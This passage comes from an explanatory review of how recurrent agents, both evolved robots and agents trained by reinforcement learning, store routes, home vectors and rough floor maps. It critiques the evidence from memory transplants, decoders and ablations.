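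These results show that the decoded directions influence what the agent does, but not that the agent consults the whole plan. The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, which might just have made certain squares repellent, so that the agent took the only other way. However, the routes they decoded after an edit had changed to follow the longer path, as expected if the agent had replanned. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point in training as its plans became decodable. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

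### Transplanting memory in a maze

Sokoban's board is always in view, but Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents that had to remember, including some that navigated 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the nine squares around them. When an agent reached the goal, it was put back at the start of the same maze with its hidden state intact, so it could explore at first and then use what it had found. The researchers trained some agents with gradient methods, but they performed the intervention described here on maze agents trained with evolution strategies, which scored each network by the length of its last path to the goal.

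After several attempts at a maze, the agents settled into one route, and their hidden states then traced the same closed loop on every trip. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state, it usually returned to the loop quickly.

Li and colleagues then compared the loops for many different routes. They described each route as a ridge on a grid, highest along the path and lower further away, so that similar routes had similar descriptions. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of hidden activities and a weighted sum of route features that rise and fall together as closely as possible, then looks for further pairs. They found at least ten such pairs with correlations above 0.7. Similar routes had similar loops, which makes this a topographic map of routes rather than places.

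The control for this result is weaker than it looks. It used random hidden states, each adjusted to produce the same action as the trained agent. The correlations in these states dropped sharply after the first three pairs, so choosing the right actions is not enough to create the pattern. But the random states did not come from a network receiving the agent's observations. An untrained recurrent network that did receive them would retain some trace of the route, and might have shown more of the pattern.

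The intervention does not depend on that control. Li and colleagues took the hidden state of an agent that had settled on a good route and gave it to the agent at the start of a new attempt. They also did this after replacing part of the state with random values. The table shows the most common time the agent took to settle.

| Hidden state at the start | Steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Blank | About 250 |
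| Settled state | About 50 |
| Settled state, keeping only the dimensions most closely related to the route | About 50 |
| Settled state, with only those dimensions randomised | About 250 |

The transplanted memory let the agent skip most of its exploration, and a small part of the hidden state was enough to do this. Randomising that part removed the whole advantage. The agent still explored and settled about as quickly as one that started with a blank memory, so randomising had not broken its ability to navigate. This makes the result easier to interpret than the homing robot's failure after Floreano and Mondada cut its recurrent connections.

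The experiment shows that the agent uses information in its hidden state to get to the goal. That information could describe the layout of the maze, but a record of one successful route would save just as many steps, and the researchers had picked out the important dimensions by their relation to routes. To test which it is, they could transplant the memory and then start the agent from a different square, or block the usual path where another was open. An agent with a stored route would have to search again, while one with a metric map, or a good enough graph of connected places, could go straight to the goal by a route it had never taken.

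## Evolved networks that must remember where they are

The homing robot could always see its lamp, so it may not have needed memory. Other researchers have evolved controllers for tasks in which current sensor readings don't determine the right action. A desert ant on a bare salt pan sees nothing that marks the direction of its nest, and a robot at a junction may get the same readings whether its goal is to the left or the right. An agent that reliably succeeds at such a task must have stored something, though perhaps only a direction or a single turn.

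An agent can acquire knowledge of its maze through evolution or during its own lifetime. If every generation lives in the same maze, a genetic algorithm can fit the network's weights to that maze, and an agent can then drive through it correctly without ever having explored it. But weights that stay fixed for life cannot specify where the agent has just been or which arm of the maze currently contains the reward. The agent has to learn this as it moves, and usually stores it in the activity of its recurrent units. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of knowledge by resetting that activity, which erases what the agent has learned but leaves what evolution put into the weights.

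### A home vector from a compass and a speed sensor

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* wanders far from its nest in search of food and then runs home in a nearly straight line. It navigates by path integration, updating a home vector as it moves. In 2005, Robert Vickerstaff and Ezequiel Di Paolo evolved simulated agents for the same task without specifying how the network should store the vector.

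Each agent started at its nest on an empty, unlimited plane. It had to visit between one and three beacons at random places, and each beacon vanished when the agent reached it. After the last one, the program turned the agent to face a random direction, so that it could not get home just by turning round. The agent then had to find the nest, which its sensors could not detect. The fitness function gave partial credit for reaching beacons and for getting close to the nest, and the most credit for a quick return. Unlike the score used for the 1996 robot, it directly rewarded homing, but it did not favour any particular kind of memory.

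The agent had sensors for the beacons, a speed sensor and two compass sensors. (It also had a sensor for food, which most of the evolved networks ignored.) If θ is the agent's heading, the compass sensors gave

C₁ = cos(θ + 45°) and C₂ = cos(θ − 45°)

The second reading equals sin(θ + 45°), so if headings are measured from an axis turned by 45°, the two sensors give the cosine and sine of the heading. These are the amounts by which a step of length 1 moves the agent along two perpendicular axes.

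Vickerstaff and Di Paolo used an unusual network in which a connection could act on another connection and change its strength, w, while the agent moved:

α dw/dt = −w + β + (incoming signals)

Without incoming signals, w drifts back to its resting value β, and the time constant α determines how slowly. If α is large, w works as an accumulator with a slow leak. The genetic algorithm set α, β and the wiring.

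After about 35,000 generations, the best agent returned to the nest in 992 of 1,000 test trials. Had it left the last beacon in a random direction, it would have hit the nest only two or three times. Its network had no hidden units at all, just six pairs of connections, and Vickerstaff and Di Paolo could trace what each pair did. One pair steered the agent towards visible beacons. In another, the connection strengths were the home vector. Each of these two strengths accumulated one compass reading multiplied by the agent's speed s:

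dx/dt = s cos θ

dy/dt = s sin θ

Here θ is measured from the turned axis, and x and y are the agent's distances from the nest along the two axes. To steer home, the network multiplied each stored value by the current reading of the other compass sensor and turned at a rate proportional to the difference:

dθ/dt = x sin θ − y cos θ

The biologist Horst Mittelstaedt had already proposed these equations, known as the bicomponent model, to describe how animals navigate. The genetic algorithm produced them without being given the model, although the designers had chosen a compass that supplied the sines and cosines.

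Suppose an ant walks 10 m east from its nest, turns left and walks 5 m north. With x pointing east and y north, its accumulators hold x = 10 and y = 5. It is facing north (θ = 90°), so its turning rate is proportional to 10 × 1 − 5 × 0 = 10, which is positive, and it turns left. It can stop turning only where 10 sin θ = 5 cos θ, at 26.6° and 206.6°. The first heading points directly away from the nest and is unstable, because any small deviation makes the ant turn further from it. The second points straight at the nest, 26.6° south of west, and there the rule corrects small deviations. The ant therefore turns left through 116.6° and walks home.

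### What a leak does to the direction home

If the accumulators leak, x and y also shrink by x/τ and y/τ per unit of time, where τ is the time constant. Suppose the ant walks 1 m per unit of time and τ is 18.38, a value that Vickerstaff and Di Paolo obtained by fitting a leaky model to the behaviour of real ants. At the end of the eastward leg, x is 18.38 × (1 − e^(−10/18.38)) = 7.7 instead of 10. During the northward leg, x falls to e^(−5/18.38) = 0.76 of that value, while y grows to 4.4.

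| Accumulators | x | y | Direction in which the ant walks home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 10 | 5 | 26.6° south of west |
| Leak with τ = 18.38 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 36.7° south of west |

The eastward leg is older, so the memory of it has faded more, and the ant turns about 10° too far. Real desert ants make this kind of error. In experiments where they walk out along an L-shaped channel, they turn too far on the way back, by an amount that depends on the shape of the L.

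The evolved network itself largely avoided the error. Its two accumulators leaked, but its sensitivity to new steps also declined during the trip, at roughly the same rate. A step taken at time t was scaled by about e^(−t/τ) when it entered the accumulators, and by another e^(−(T−t)/τ) by the end of the outward trip at time T. The product is e^(−T/τ) for every step, so old and new steps counted equally and the direction was right. To compare the network with ants, Vickerstaff and Di Paolo simplified it, removed this compensation, and fitted τ to one of three experiments with L-shaped channels. With the same τ, the simplified model also matched the other two experiments, about as well as earlier models designed by hand to fit the ants.

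This is good evidence that a leak could explain the ants' turning errors, but the same leak makes the ants stop much too early. Ants that walk out along a straight line begin searching for the nest before they reach it, and the shortfall grows with distance. In the leaky model, an ant that has walked d metres out walks back

τ ln(2 − e^(−d/τ))

before its accumulators reach zero. The data for straight walks fit a τ of 193.6, with which an ant that has gone out 40 m starts to search after 33 m. With the 18.38 from the L-shaped walks, it would give up after 12 m. Vickerstaff and Di Paolo acknowledge that one time constant cannot fit both sets of data, and that the leak would have to vary for some unknown reason.

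Vickerstaff and Di Paolo's account of how ants search needs no extra assumption. When the agent reaches the point where x and y are zero, it overshoots. It is then facing away from home, which is the unstable heading, so the steering rule soon turns it round and it crosses the point again. It keeps looping around the place where the nest should be. When they removed the nest and averaged many of these searches, the agent's positions formed a bell-shaped peak around the missing nest, as the positions of searching ants do. Selection did not reward this pattern directly, but agents that searched efficiently got home sooner and scored higher. Unlike ants, the agents did not search more widely after a longer trip, at least over the short range of distances tested.

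The agent stored only a vector. Its plane had no layout to learn, and the beacons moved from trial to trial, so evolution could build in only the method of path integration, and the agent had to build up the vector on each trip. Although it held the vector in connection strengths, these started from the same resting values on every trip and changed with every step, so they served the same purpose as activity does in an ordinary recurrent network.

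The network evolved to hold its memory longer when the task required it. Vickerstaff and Di Paolo evolved the network further while holding the agent still at the last beacon, eventually for up to 50 times as long as the longest direct trip home. The wiring stayed the same, but the accumulators' time constant rose from 8.4 to 113.8, and the best agent still got home in 931 of 1,000 trials.

### How much the compass contributed

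The circuit evolved easily only with the right components. Agents with ordinary networks, whose connection strengths are fixed, got home in 989 of 1,000 trials when moving at a constant speed, but they looped and zigzagged on the way. When the speed varied, every run with these networks failed, probably because they had no simple way to multiply speed by heading. The shape of the compass response also mattered. When straight lines replaced the cosine curve, the best agent succeeded in 399 of 1,000 trials at constant speed. With a narrow response like that of a rat's head-direction cells, the best agent succeeded in 56.

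Haferlach, Wessnitzer and colleagues (2007), in *Evolving a Neural Model of Insect Path Integration*, criticised this dependence on a sinusoidal compass and evolved a different network. It had three direction cells, each most active at its own preferred heading, and three memory neurons, each of which accumulated the activity of one direction cell. Together, the memory neurons stored the home vector. During the return, each one turned the agent away from the direction it had recorded on the way out. The network also steered a real robot.

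This network owed at least as much to its designers. After the first runs found no acceptable solution, Haferlach and colleagues required every direction cell to connect to at least one memory neuron, which comes close to specifying the accumulators. Their direction cells were also more like the earlier compass than the criticism suggests. By their formula, a cell's activity, apart from noise, is the cosine of the angle between its preferred heading and the actual one. Vickerstaff and Di Paolo responded to the comparison in a published comment, *Regarding Compass Response Functions For Modeling Path Integration* (2008).

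Since then, biologists have mapped the wiring of the central complex, an insect brain region involved in navigation. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* finds little sign in the fruit fly of the structured recurrent connections that one hand-designed model used to store a home vector. It suggests the circuit could instead accumulate the fly's direction and distance of travel directly, which is closer to what both evolved networks do.

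Gradient training can also produce path integration. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), recurrent agents trained with rewards found an unmarked goal on a track, even at speeds they had not encountered in training.

### From a vector to something like a map

A home vector changes with every step, so an animal that wants to return to a good feeding place has to store a copy of the vector it had there. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* proposes that when an insect finds food, the current activity of its accumulator cells sets the strengths of a memory neuron's synapses. The current vector would then be stored in neural activity, and the remembered one in synaptic weights that changed during the insect's own life.

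With two such memories, an insect could take the kind of shortcut that Ou and colleagues suggested for their drone. Suppose it has stored one feeding place at (10, 5) and another at (4, 9), in metres east and north of the nest. If it finds no food at the first, it can subtract the first vector from the second to get (−6, 4), then go straight to the second place, 6 m west and 4 m north, along a line it has never travelled. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* notes that researchers often treat this ability as strong evidence for a cognitive map. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* explains insect navigation without such a map, using similar vector storage and subtraction.

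The disagreement is partly about what the word "map" means. Such vectors can be used to calculate the distances and directions between stored places, which is part of what a metric map provides. But they contain no information about the ground in between, so an insect that relied on them alone would walk into any wall in its path. The evolved agents had even less information, because they kept one vector at a time and used it only to go home.

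### Remembering one turn

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, Blynel evolved a network to control a simulated Khepera robot that had to remember which arm of a T-shaped maze contained a reward. The robot could sense nearby walls, but its floor sensor detected the reward zone only when the robot was on it. The reward stayed in the same arm for five trials. In the first trial, the robot had time to explore both arms. In the other four, it had only half as long, and the wrong arm contained a zone that ended its life. Blynel reset the network's activity only after each set of five trials, and the weights stayed fixed during the trials.

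In 6 of 10 evolutionary runs, the best robot ended every trial in the reward zone. One of these robots always turned right at first. If the reward was on the right, it stayed there and turned right again in later trials. If it found nothing there, it went on to the left arm and turned left from then on.

Three of the robot's four hidden neurons behaved much the same in the two situations, but the fourth, H2, did not. Its internal state was −1.27 after a first trial with the reward on the left and 2.11 after one with the reward on the right. To test whether H2 was the memory, Blynel started the robot 51 times with a blank network, each time setting only H2 to a value from −2.5 to 2.5. As predicted, the robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1.

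H2 could hold the information because its state carried over from one trial to the next. Each neuron in this type of network has its own time constant, and evolution can make some neurons change slowly and others quickly.

During its life, the robot therefore learned only whether to turn left or right. The maze had the same shape in every generation, so evolution could build everything else into the weights, including how to follow the corridors, when to turn and what to do on finding an empty arm. The experiment does not show whether H2 stood for a place or a turn, since the two would differ only if the robot entered the junction from another side. Blynel concluded that an agent does not need a cognitive map in environments like these, but left open whether it would need one in more complex ones.

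In a simpler task, the robot could move only along a line, and Blynel moved the reward to the other end after three trials. The robot went to the old end once more, found nothing, reversed, and went straight to the new end in the remaining trials, so it could replace what it had stored. In *Exploring the T-Maze*, Blynel and Floreano (2003) extended the approach to a maze with two successive junctions and tested a single-junction controller on a real robot.

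A network can also adapt by changing its connections while the robot drives. In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, Blynel and Floreano compared such networks with ones whose connections stay fixed. According to Blynel, the networks with changeable connections coped better when the surroundings changed after evolution, but those with fixed connections were easier to evolve for tasks that resemble learning.

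### A map of routes

Setting one neuron before Blynel's robot started could send it left or right. Paine and Tani (2005), in *How hierarchical control self-organizes in artificial adaptive systems*, extended this to longer routes. The route to any goal in their maze passed three junctions, so the maze had 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 goals, each with its own sequence of turns. A simulated Khepera always started from the same place and sensed only nearby walls.

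The network contained two "task neurons". For each controller, the genetic algorithm evolved one set of weights and time constants, along with twelve pairs of starting values for the task neurons. The robot made a separate journey with each pair, and its score depended mainly on how many different goals it reached reliably. Paine and Tani compared a fully connected network with one that had the same number of weights but was divided into an upper and a lower part, joined only by two "bottleneck" neurons. The lower part connected to the sensors and motors, and the upper part contained the task neurons. Over 20 runs, the divided networks reached 5.1 goals on average and the fully connected ones reached 2.3.

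Paine and Tani then took a divided network that reached six goals and started it from 441 combinations of task-neuron values, spread evenly over a square grid. One line separated the starting values that led to a first turn to the left from those that led to a first turn to the right. Further lines divided each of these regions according to the second turn, and the resulting smaller regions according to the third. Starting values that were close together usually produced routes that began the same way.

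This is a topographic map, but its neighbouring points correspond to similar sequences of turns rather than neighbouring places. Two goals can be close together in the maze and far apart on the grid if their routes differ at the first junction.

The order is not very surprising, because in a network whose activity changes smoothly, two nearly equal starting values produce nearly the same activity at first and may diverge later. The first turn should therefore depend on large differences between starting values and the third on small ones. The evidence that the robot uses these values is much better than the evidence that the homing robot uses its contour maps, because Paine and Tani set the values themselves and watched the robot take the corresponding routes.

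They also tested what each of the two parts of the network did. When they clamped the bottleneck neurons at various values, the robot turned left at the first junction for some values, turned right for others, and hit a wall for the rest. The lower part could therefore handle corridors and corners once it received a direction. When they cut the connections between the bottleneck neurons and the lower part, the upper part's activity hardly changed. The upper part still went through its sequence of turns at the usual times, although it received no information about the robot's progress.

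The upper part therefore produced each turn signal after a certain time, without keeping track of where the robot was. This worked because the maze never changed and the robot drove through it at a predictable speed. In a maze with longer corridors, the signal for the second turn might come before the robot reached the second junction. Paine and Tani accept that a more variable environment would require more influence from the sensors.

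All the robot's knowledge in this experiment came from evolution. Its routes depended on its weights and evolved starting values, and it learned nothing on one journey that it could use on the next. The starting values selected the route, and the network's activity only carried it out. The maze agents of Li and colleagues also had a topographic map of routes, but each maze was new to them, so they had to store the route in their activity rather than their weights.

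### Place and intention in a triple T-maze

*Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (Zou, Scott and colleagues, 2021) uses a task from rat experiments that seems to require both a sense of place and a memory of past choices. A simulated robot could reach any of four rewards from a home position by making a series of turns, and it returned home after each visit. It earned 1 point for each new reward and lost 0.2 for each repeat visit. It could earn up to one more point for completing its trips, so a perfect score was 5.

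The robot had eight proximity sensors, an accelerometer and a small camera that gave 80 brightness values. These 91 inputs fed 50 recurrent neurons, all connected to one another, which drove the two wheels. The genetic algorithm evolved all 7,150 weights. To help the robot, the designers made doors close behind it so that it could not turn back, and they added a built-in routine that steered it away from walls when it got too close.

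To find out how the robot's location affected its network's activity, Zou and colleagues divided the maze into 110 small areas. For each area, they averaged the activity of the network's 50 neurons over 15 trials. They then matched activity from five new trials to the area with the most similar average. This identified the right area 58% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Unlike a rat's place cells, single neurons did not seem to carry information about location, but the robot's location could be read from all the neurons together.

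The 58% could come entirely from what the robot was seeing at the time, since the walls had landmarks and the robot had a camera. Zou and colleagues did not apply the same matching method to the raw sensor readings or to a network with random weights, so the result does not show that the robot remembered its location.

They used the same method to find out whether the activity in a corridor indicated where the robot would go next or where it had been:

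| Where the robot was | What the activity had to indicate | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first junction | Which of four rewards it would visit | 41% | 25% |
| Before the second junction, left side | Which of two rewards it would visit | 77% | 50% |
| Before the second junction, right side | Which of two rewards it would visit | 69% | 50% |
| Returning on the left side | Which of two rewards it had visited | 47% | 50% |
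| Returning on the right side | Which of two rewards it had visited | 55% | 50% |

The network's activity predicted the robot's next turn, as the activity of some neurons in the rat hippocampus does. A simpler explanation than planning may be that the robot had already begun to drift to one side, and the activity reflected the resulting change in its camera and proximity sensor readings.

The last two rows are the most puzzling, because a robot that avoids repeats must retain something about where it has been. Zou and colleagues conclude that the network must have had this information even though their analysis did not find it. The matching method may have been unable to detect the form it took. But the robot may instead have needed less memory than they assumed. In one perfect trial, a robot visited the rewards in the order 1, 4, 3, 2, and a robot that always follows such a cycle has to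 remember only its latest visit. Each of the five evolved robots had its own preferred order.

The scores also make it unclear how much the robots remembered. The best robots averaged 3.65 over the test trials. A robot with no memory could score about the same by picking one of the four rewards at random on every trip and always getting home. In five trips, it would visit 3.05 different rewards on average and make 1.95 repeats, for a score of 3.05 + 1 − 0.2 × 1.95 = 3.66. In four trips, it would score about 3.5. The evolved robots had time for about five trips, judging by how long the successful ones took during evolution. Some may well have done better than chance, since individual trials were perfect, but the average is not evidence of memory.

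Zou and colleagues tested what the performance depended on by shuffling parts of the system at random at every time step:

| What they shuffled | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 |
| Accelerometer readings | 3.49 |
| Proximity readings | 3.29 |
| Camera image | 3.21 |
| Recurrent weights | 2.95 |
| Input weights | 2.93 |
| Output weights | 2.84 |

They report that shuffling any one sense made no significant difference, while shuffling any set of weights did, and conclude that the recurrent network's dynamics were the key to performance. The first result suggests that the robot could manage without any one sense, but they never shuffled all the senses together. The second is harder to interpret, because shuffling the recurrent weights, like cutting the homing robot's recurrent connections, disrupts more than memory. A robot whose output weights changed at random at every step still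 earned 78% of the normal score, so the doors and the wall-avoiding routine must have accounted for much of that score.

The maze had the same layout in every generation, so evolution could have encoded its corridors and junctions in the network's weights. The robot itself only had to remember which rewards it had visited. This would have been difficult because each neuron directly retained only 1% of its previous activity, and a trip lasted hundreds of steps. The network would have had to sustain a pattern of activity across its neurons for most of a minute. Zou and colleagues could have tested whether it did by resetting all 50 neurons each time the robot came home. If the robot then repeated its visits more often, it had been keeping a record in its neural activity. If nothing changed, its choices had depended on its weights, its senses and the direction it was facing.

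## Maps in agents that navigate without sight

The evolved networks stored a home vector, a turn or a choice among learned routes, but none clearly stored the layout of a place. The strongest known case of a detailed map in a general-purpose recurrent memory comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to navigate unfamiliar houses without sight. Georgia Tech (2023) reported that the work won one of four outstanding paper awards at a machine-learning conference, and quoted Wijmans as saying "the result was mapping".

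### Finding a point in an unfamiliar house

Each trip started at a random place in a digital replica of a real house. The agent had to reach a point specified relative to its start, such as 5 m north and 2 m west. At each step it could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

The agent received the goal's position, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action and, within half a metre of the goal, its distance from it. The simulator supplied the agent's position without error, so the agent did not need path integration. Whether supplying the position counts as pre-wiring is debatable. No input showed where the walls were, so the agent could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position had not changed as it normally would.

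These inputs fed an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent network that learns when to keep, overwrite or use what it has stored. It had three layers of 512 units with two stored values per unit, so its memory was a list of 3,072 numbers. This list had no spatial layout, unlike the memory of the Sokoban agent, which had a place for every square of the board.

Stopping at the goal earned a reward of 2.5. Every other step earned

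reward = (reduction in the remaining distance to the goal) − 0.001

where the remaining distance followed the shortest walkable path. A 25-cm step along the best route therefore earned 0.249, while a step into a dead end lost about as much, even if it led straight towards the goal. The reward depended on the floor plan, but it only guided the changes to the weights during training. The agent never received it as an input, and it did not require the agent to store a map.

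Wijmans and colleagues trained the blind agent for about two billion steps in 483 houses, then tested it on 1,008 trips in 18 other houses. It reached the goal on 95.1% of the trips. They also measured path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, or zero if the agent fails. The blind agent averaged 62.9%, about what an agent would score by walking 16 m when the shortest path is 10 m. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, had a success rate of 94.0% and an efficiency of 83.0%.

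The blind agent spent most of its time near walls, probably because it could find them only by touch. But it navigated more efficiently than a simple wall-following rule. Wijmans and colleagues programmed a second agent to head for the goal, follow any wall it hit until it got past, and then head for the goal again. They even specified whether it should turn left or right at each wall. This second agent always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46.0%.

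### How far back the memory goes

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much of its past the agent used by clearing its memory at each step and feeding it only its last k sets of inputs. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. It had its own position and the goal's, so it could have headed in the right direction, but it had no record of the walls in its way. Its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, enough steps for it to travel 89 m on average.

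The network had not learned to work with such a short memory, so this test overstates the damage. Agents trained with a fixed limit from the start did better, but they did not match the original agent even with 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers could feasibly train.

However, a memory that lasts a long time may hold little information. If the agent had decided hundreds of steps earlier to keep a wall on its left, that decision would take up one bit, like the turn stored by Blynel's robot, but erasing it would also disrupt the trip.

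The memory also contained information about collisions. A linear probe identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused one, and a probe using only ten of the 3,072 numbers reached 96%. The agent's current inputs include its present position and last action but not its previous position. They are not enough to detect a collision, so the network must have kept information from at least one step earlier. Wijmans and colleagues compared these accuracies with the 50% expected from guessing, not with an untrained LSTM, which might also retain a trace of the previous position.

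### Giving the memory to a second agent

The best evidence for a map comes from an experiment in which Wijmans and colleagues copied one agent's memory into another. They copied the memory after the first agent had reached its goal, then put the second agent at the same start and gave it the same goal. The second agent had the same design, but they had trained it separately to use such memories. In houses new to both agents, the second agent's efficiency was 85.0%.

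The memory accounts for only part of the increase from 62.9% to 85.0%, because the second agent never had to repeat a trip on which the first had failed. A second agent that started with a blank memory reached about 72%, so the memory added about 13 percentage points.

Wijmans and colleagues also made a comparison that the 1996 experiment lacked. They led an untrained LSTM along the trained agent's path and transplanted the resulting memory, which was no more useful than a blank one. Both networks had received the same inputs, so the trained one must have learned to store them in a useful form.

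The transplanted memory worked equally well when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start. The memory is therefore unlikely to be a sequence of turns, since the agent would have had to reverse it. But the agent always has access to its current position, so it could follow a stored trail of positions in either direction.

The second agent saved distance mainly by skipping detours. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 trips by hand and found that 62% contained at least one excursion, a stretch of path that roughly formed a loop. Excursions averaged 8.2 m. The second agent also took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. When the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path averaged 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's, and 0.55 m on the way back.

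These distances are fairly small. If the first agent follows two walls that meet at a right angle, for 2 m each, and the second cuts straight across, the diagonal is on average 0.5 m from the first path. The typical shortcut was therefore more like cutting a corner in a room than finding another door, although some may have been larger.

A trail of positions with the loops removed, and a general tendency to cut corners, might explain much of this. A stricter test would send the second agent to a place that was neither the start nor the goal. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They accept that their agents do not fully meet O'Keefe and Nadel's definition of a cognitive map, which requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is.

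The researchers tested whether the memory could partly replace the position input. Second agents trained without position or heading readings could often complete trips of up to 5 m using only the transplanted memory and a record of their last action. For this test, the researchers had to add a reward for turning in the right direction.

### How detailed the decoded floor plan is

Wijmans and colleagues then trained a separate network, a decoder, to turn the agent's final memory into a floor plan showing where it was possible to walk. The decoder made predictions only within 2.5 m of the agent's path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, a measure known as intersection over union:

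overlap = (cells free in both plans) / (cells free in at least one plan)

In this invented example, the true plan has a corridor one cell wide that runs east along row B and turns south at the end. In the decoder's version, the corridor is two cells wide and has no turn.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wall | wall | wall | wall | wall |
| B | found | found | found | found | missed |
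| C | invented | invented | invented | invented | missed |
| D | wall | wall | wall | missed | missed |

Four free cells are "found", four are "missed", and four walls are wrongly drawn as free space ("invented"). The overlap is 4/12 = 33%. Correctly drawn walls do not count.

Over 5,000 trips in new houses, the average overlap was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained network's. If a decoded plan has as much free space as the true one, a 32.5% overlap means about 49% of its free space is in the right place, and a 12.5% overlap means about 22% is. Wijmans and colleagues call the maps "surprisingly detailed", which is fair for an agent that can find obstacles only by bumping into them. But a typical plan is still rough, with about as many errors as the one above.

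Part of the sketch comes from the decoder, which had learned what houses look like. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, although the agent had never touched one there. Wijmans and colleagues say that the agent's memory is necessary but not sufficient for such predictions. The decoder for the untrained memory had also learned what houses look like, so that alone does not explain the 20-point difference.

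A remembered path might explain much more of it, because every place the agent has walked must be free space. A decoder given only the agent's past positions could draw a corridor around them. Comparing its floor plans with those decoded from the agent's memory would show whether the agent had stored anything about the house beyond where it had been.

The type of decoder also affects how much of a map can be recovered. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded grid worlds from a language model's activity. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, and a linear probe identified 39.1%. The researchers concluded that the model encoded the grid in a nonlinear form, but a flexible decoder may also compute part of the layout itself. The decoder used for the blind agent's floor plans had several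 nonlinear layers.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a plan is useful. If the decoder in the example had drawn the corridor perfectly except for one missing cell in the middle, the overlap would be 7/8 = 88%, but the gap would block any route from one end to the other. Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with a MOLE*, found a similar difference in agents with sight. They decoded plans from several agents' memories and checked whether the plans contained routes to places that were really reachable. Plans from an agent trained only by reward had an overlap of 31.0%, but only 37.9% of the routes worked. Another training method gave a lower overlap, 19.8%, but 66.5% of the routes worked.

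### The memory leaves out detours

If the agent stored a full map of everywhere it had been, its memory should include dead ends as well as the final route. To check, Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict the agent's earlier positions from its memory. The average error was 1.0 m for positions 100 steps in the past, compared with 3.2 m when the decoder used the memory from an unrelated trip.

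The decoders did worse on positions that were part of a detour. In one example, the decoder's confidence that the agent had visited a point was much lower for points on a loop than for points before and after it. Wijmans and colleagues concluded that the agent forgets detours and remembers what is relevant to reaching its goal.

This partly explains the second agent's shortcuts. The memory it received contained little of the detour, so it did not have to choose between the detour and the direct route. The result also makes the memory look less like a floor plan. A map for general use would include a dead-end room, since someone may later want to go there, but the blind agent had one goal per trip and lost its memory afterwards.

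### Training in a single house

Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents of the same design in three houses, with each agent trained in only one. These agents received their position in fixed coordinates instead of relative to the start, so a given pair of numbers always meant the same spot. Their paths were 99% efficient and did not follow walls, but the agents never reached the goal in a house they hadn't trained in.

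When the house and coordinates were fixed, the agent's current position, heading and goal determined the best move, so a reactive strategy was enough. In the main experiment, the layout and the meaning of the coordinates changed from trip to trip, so the agent had to learn where the walls were as it went.

The homing robot evolved in one arena, which is more like the single-house case. To favour a map in the robot's neural activity, Floreano and Mondada would have had to vary the arena in ways the robot could discover only by exploring.

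### No conclusive map in sighted agents

Wijmans and colleagues applied the same floor-plan decoder to an agent with a depth camera and found that the untrained network had slightly higher overlap than the trained one. They then calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the decoder's accuracy on free cells and its accuracy on wall cells, and the trained network did better.

The two measures can give conflicting results, as in the example corridor. The table compares the plan drawn above with one that marks every cell as free, and also includes the results for the sighted agent.

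| Decoded plan | Overlap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Example plan above | 33% | 58% |
| Every cell marked free | 40% | 50% |
| Sighted agent, trained | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Sighted agent, untrained | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Marking everything as free gives a higher overlap than the example plan, even though such a map contains no information about the layout. The decoder for the untrained sighted network may have been doing something similar. If so, the trained agent's memory did contain some information about walls, and overlap was the wrong way to measure it. Marking everything as free would also be a useful comparison for the blind agents' 32.5%.

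Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the result is not convincing evidence either way. They could not use the memory transplant because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, which leaves a second agent little room to improve. They also point out that a sighted agent might store something sparser, such as a graph of connected places, and get the details from its camera.

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) found more positive evidence in a real robot with a camera and distance sensors. They trained its recurrent network in simulation and decoded a floor plan of the 3-by-3-m area around the robot from the network's memory. The decoded plans matched the real building well, even around doors and glass walls. In tests of at most 20 trips each, erasing the memory every three seconds reduced the success rate from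 100% to 75%. The robot got stuck because it no longer retained which areas it had explored.

But the robot could see much of that 3-by-3-m area, so its memory may have held mostly its current view. The decoded plans were least accurate in the sensors' blind zone. A robot with a good map of what it had just passed should have been able to fill in some of that zone. Janny and colleagues also found no evidence of correct long-term plans. They describe a kind of "tunnel vision", in which the robot committed to long routes that a person would quickly have recognized as hopeless.

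### Closing off easier solutions

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that maps emerge only when the task has no trivial solution. Reinforcement learning tends to find one if it exists, and an agent that can see an obstacle does not need to remember it. Removing sight forces the agent to use its memory, much as noise in Seth's simulation made a fixed driving routine unreliable.

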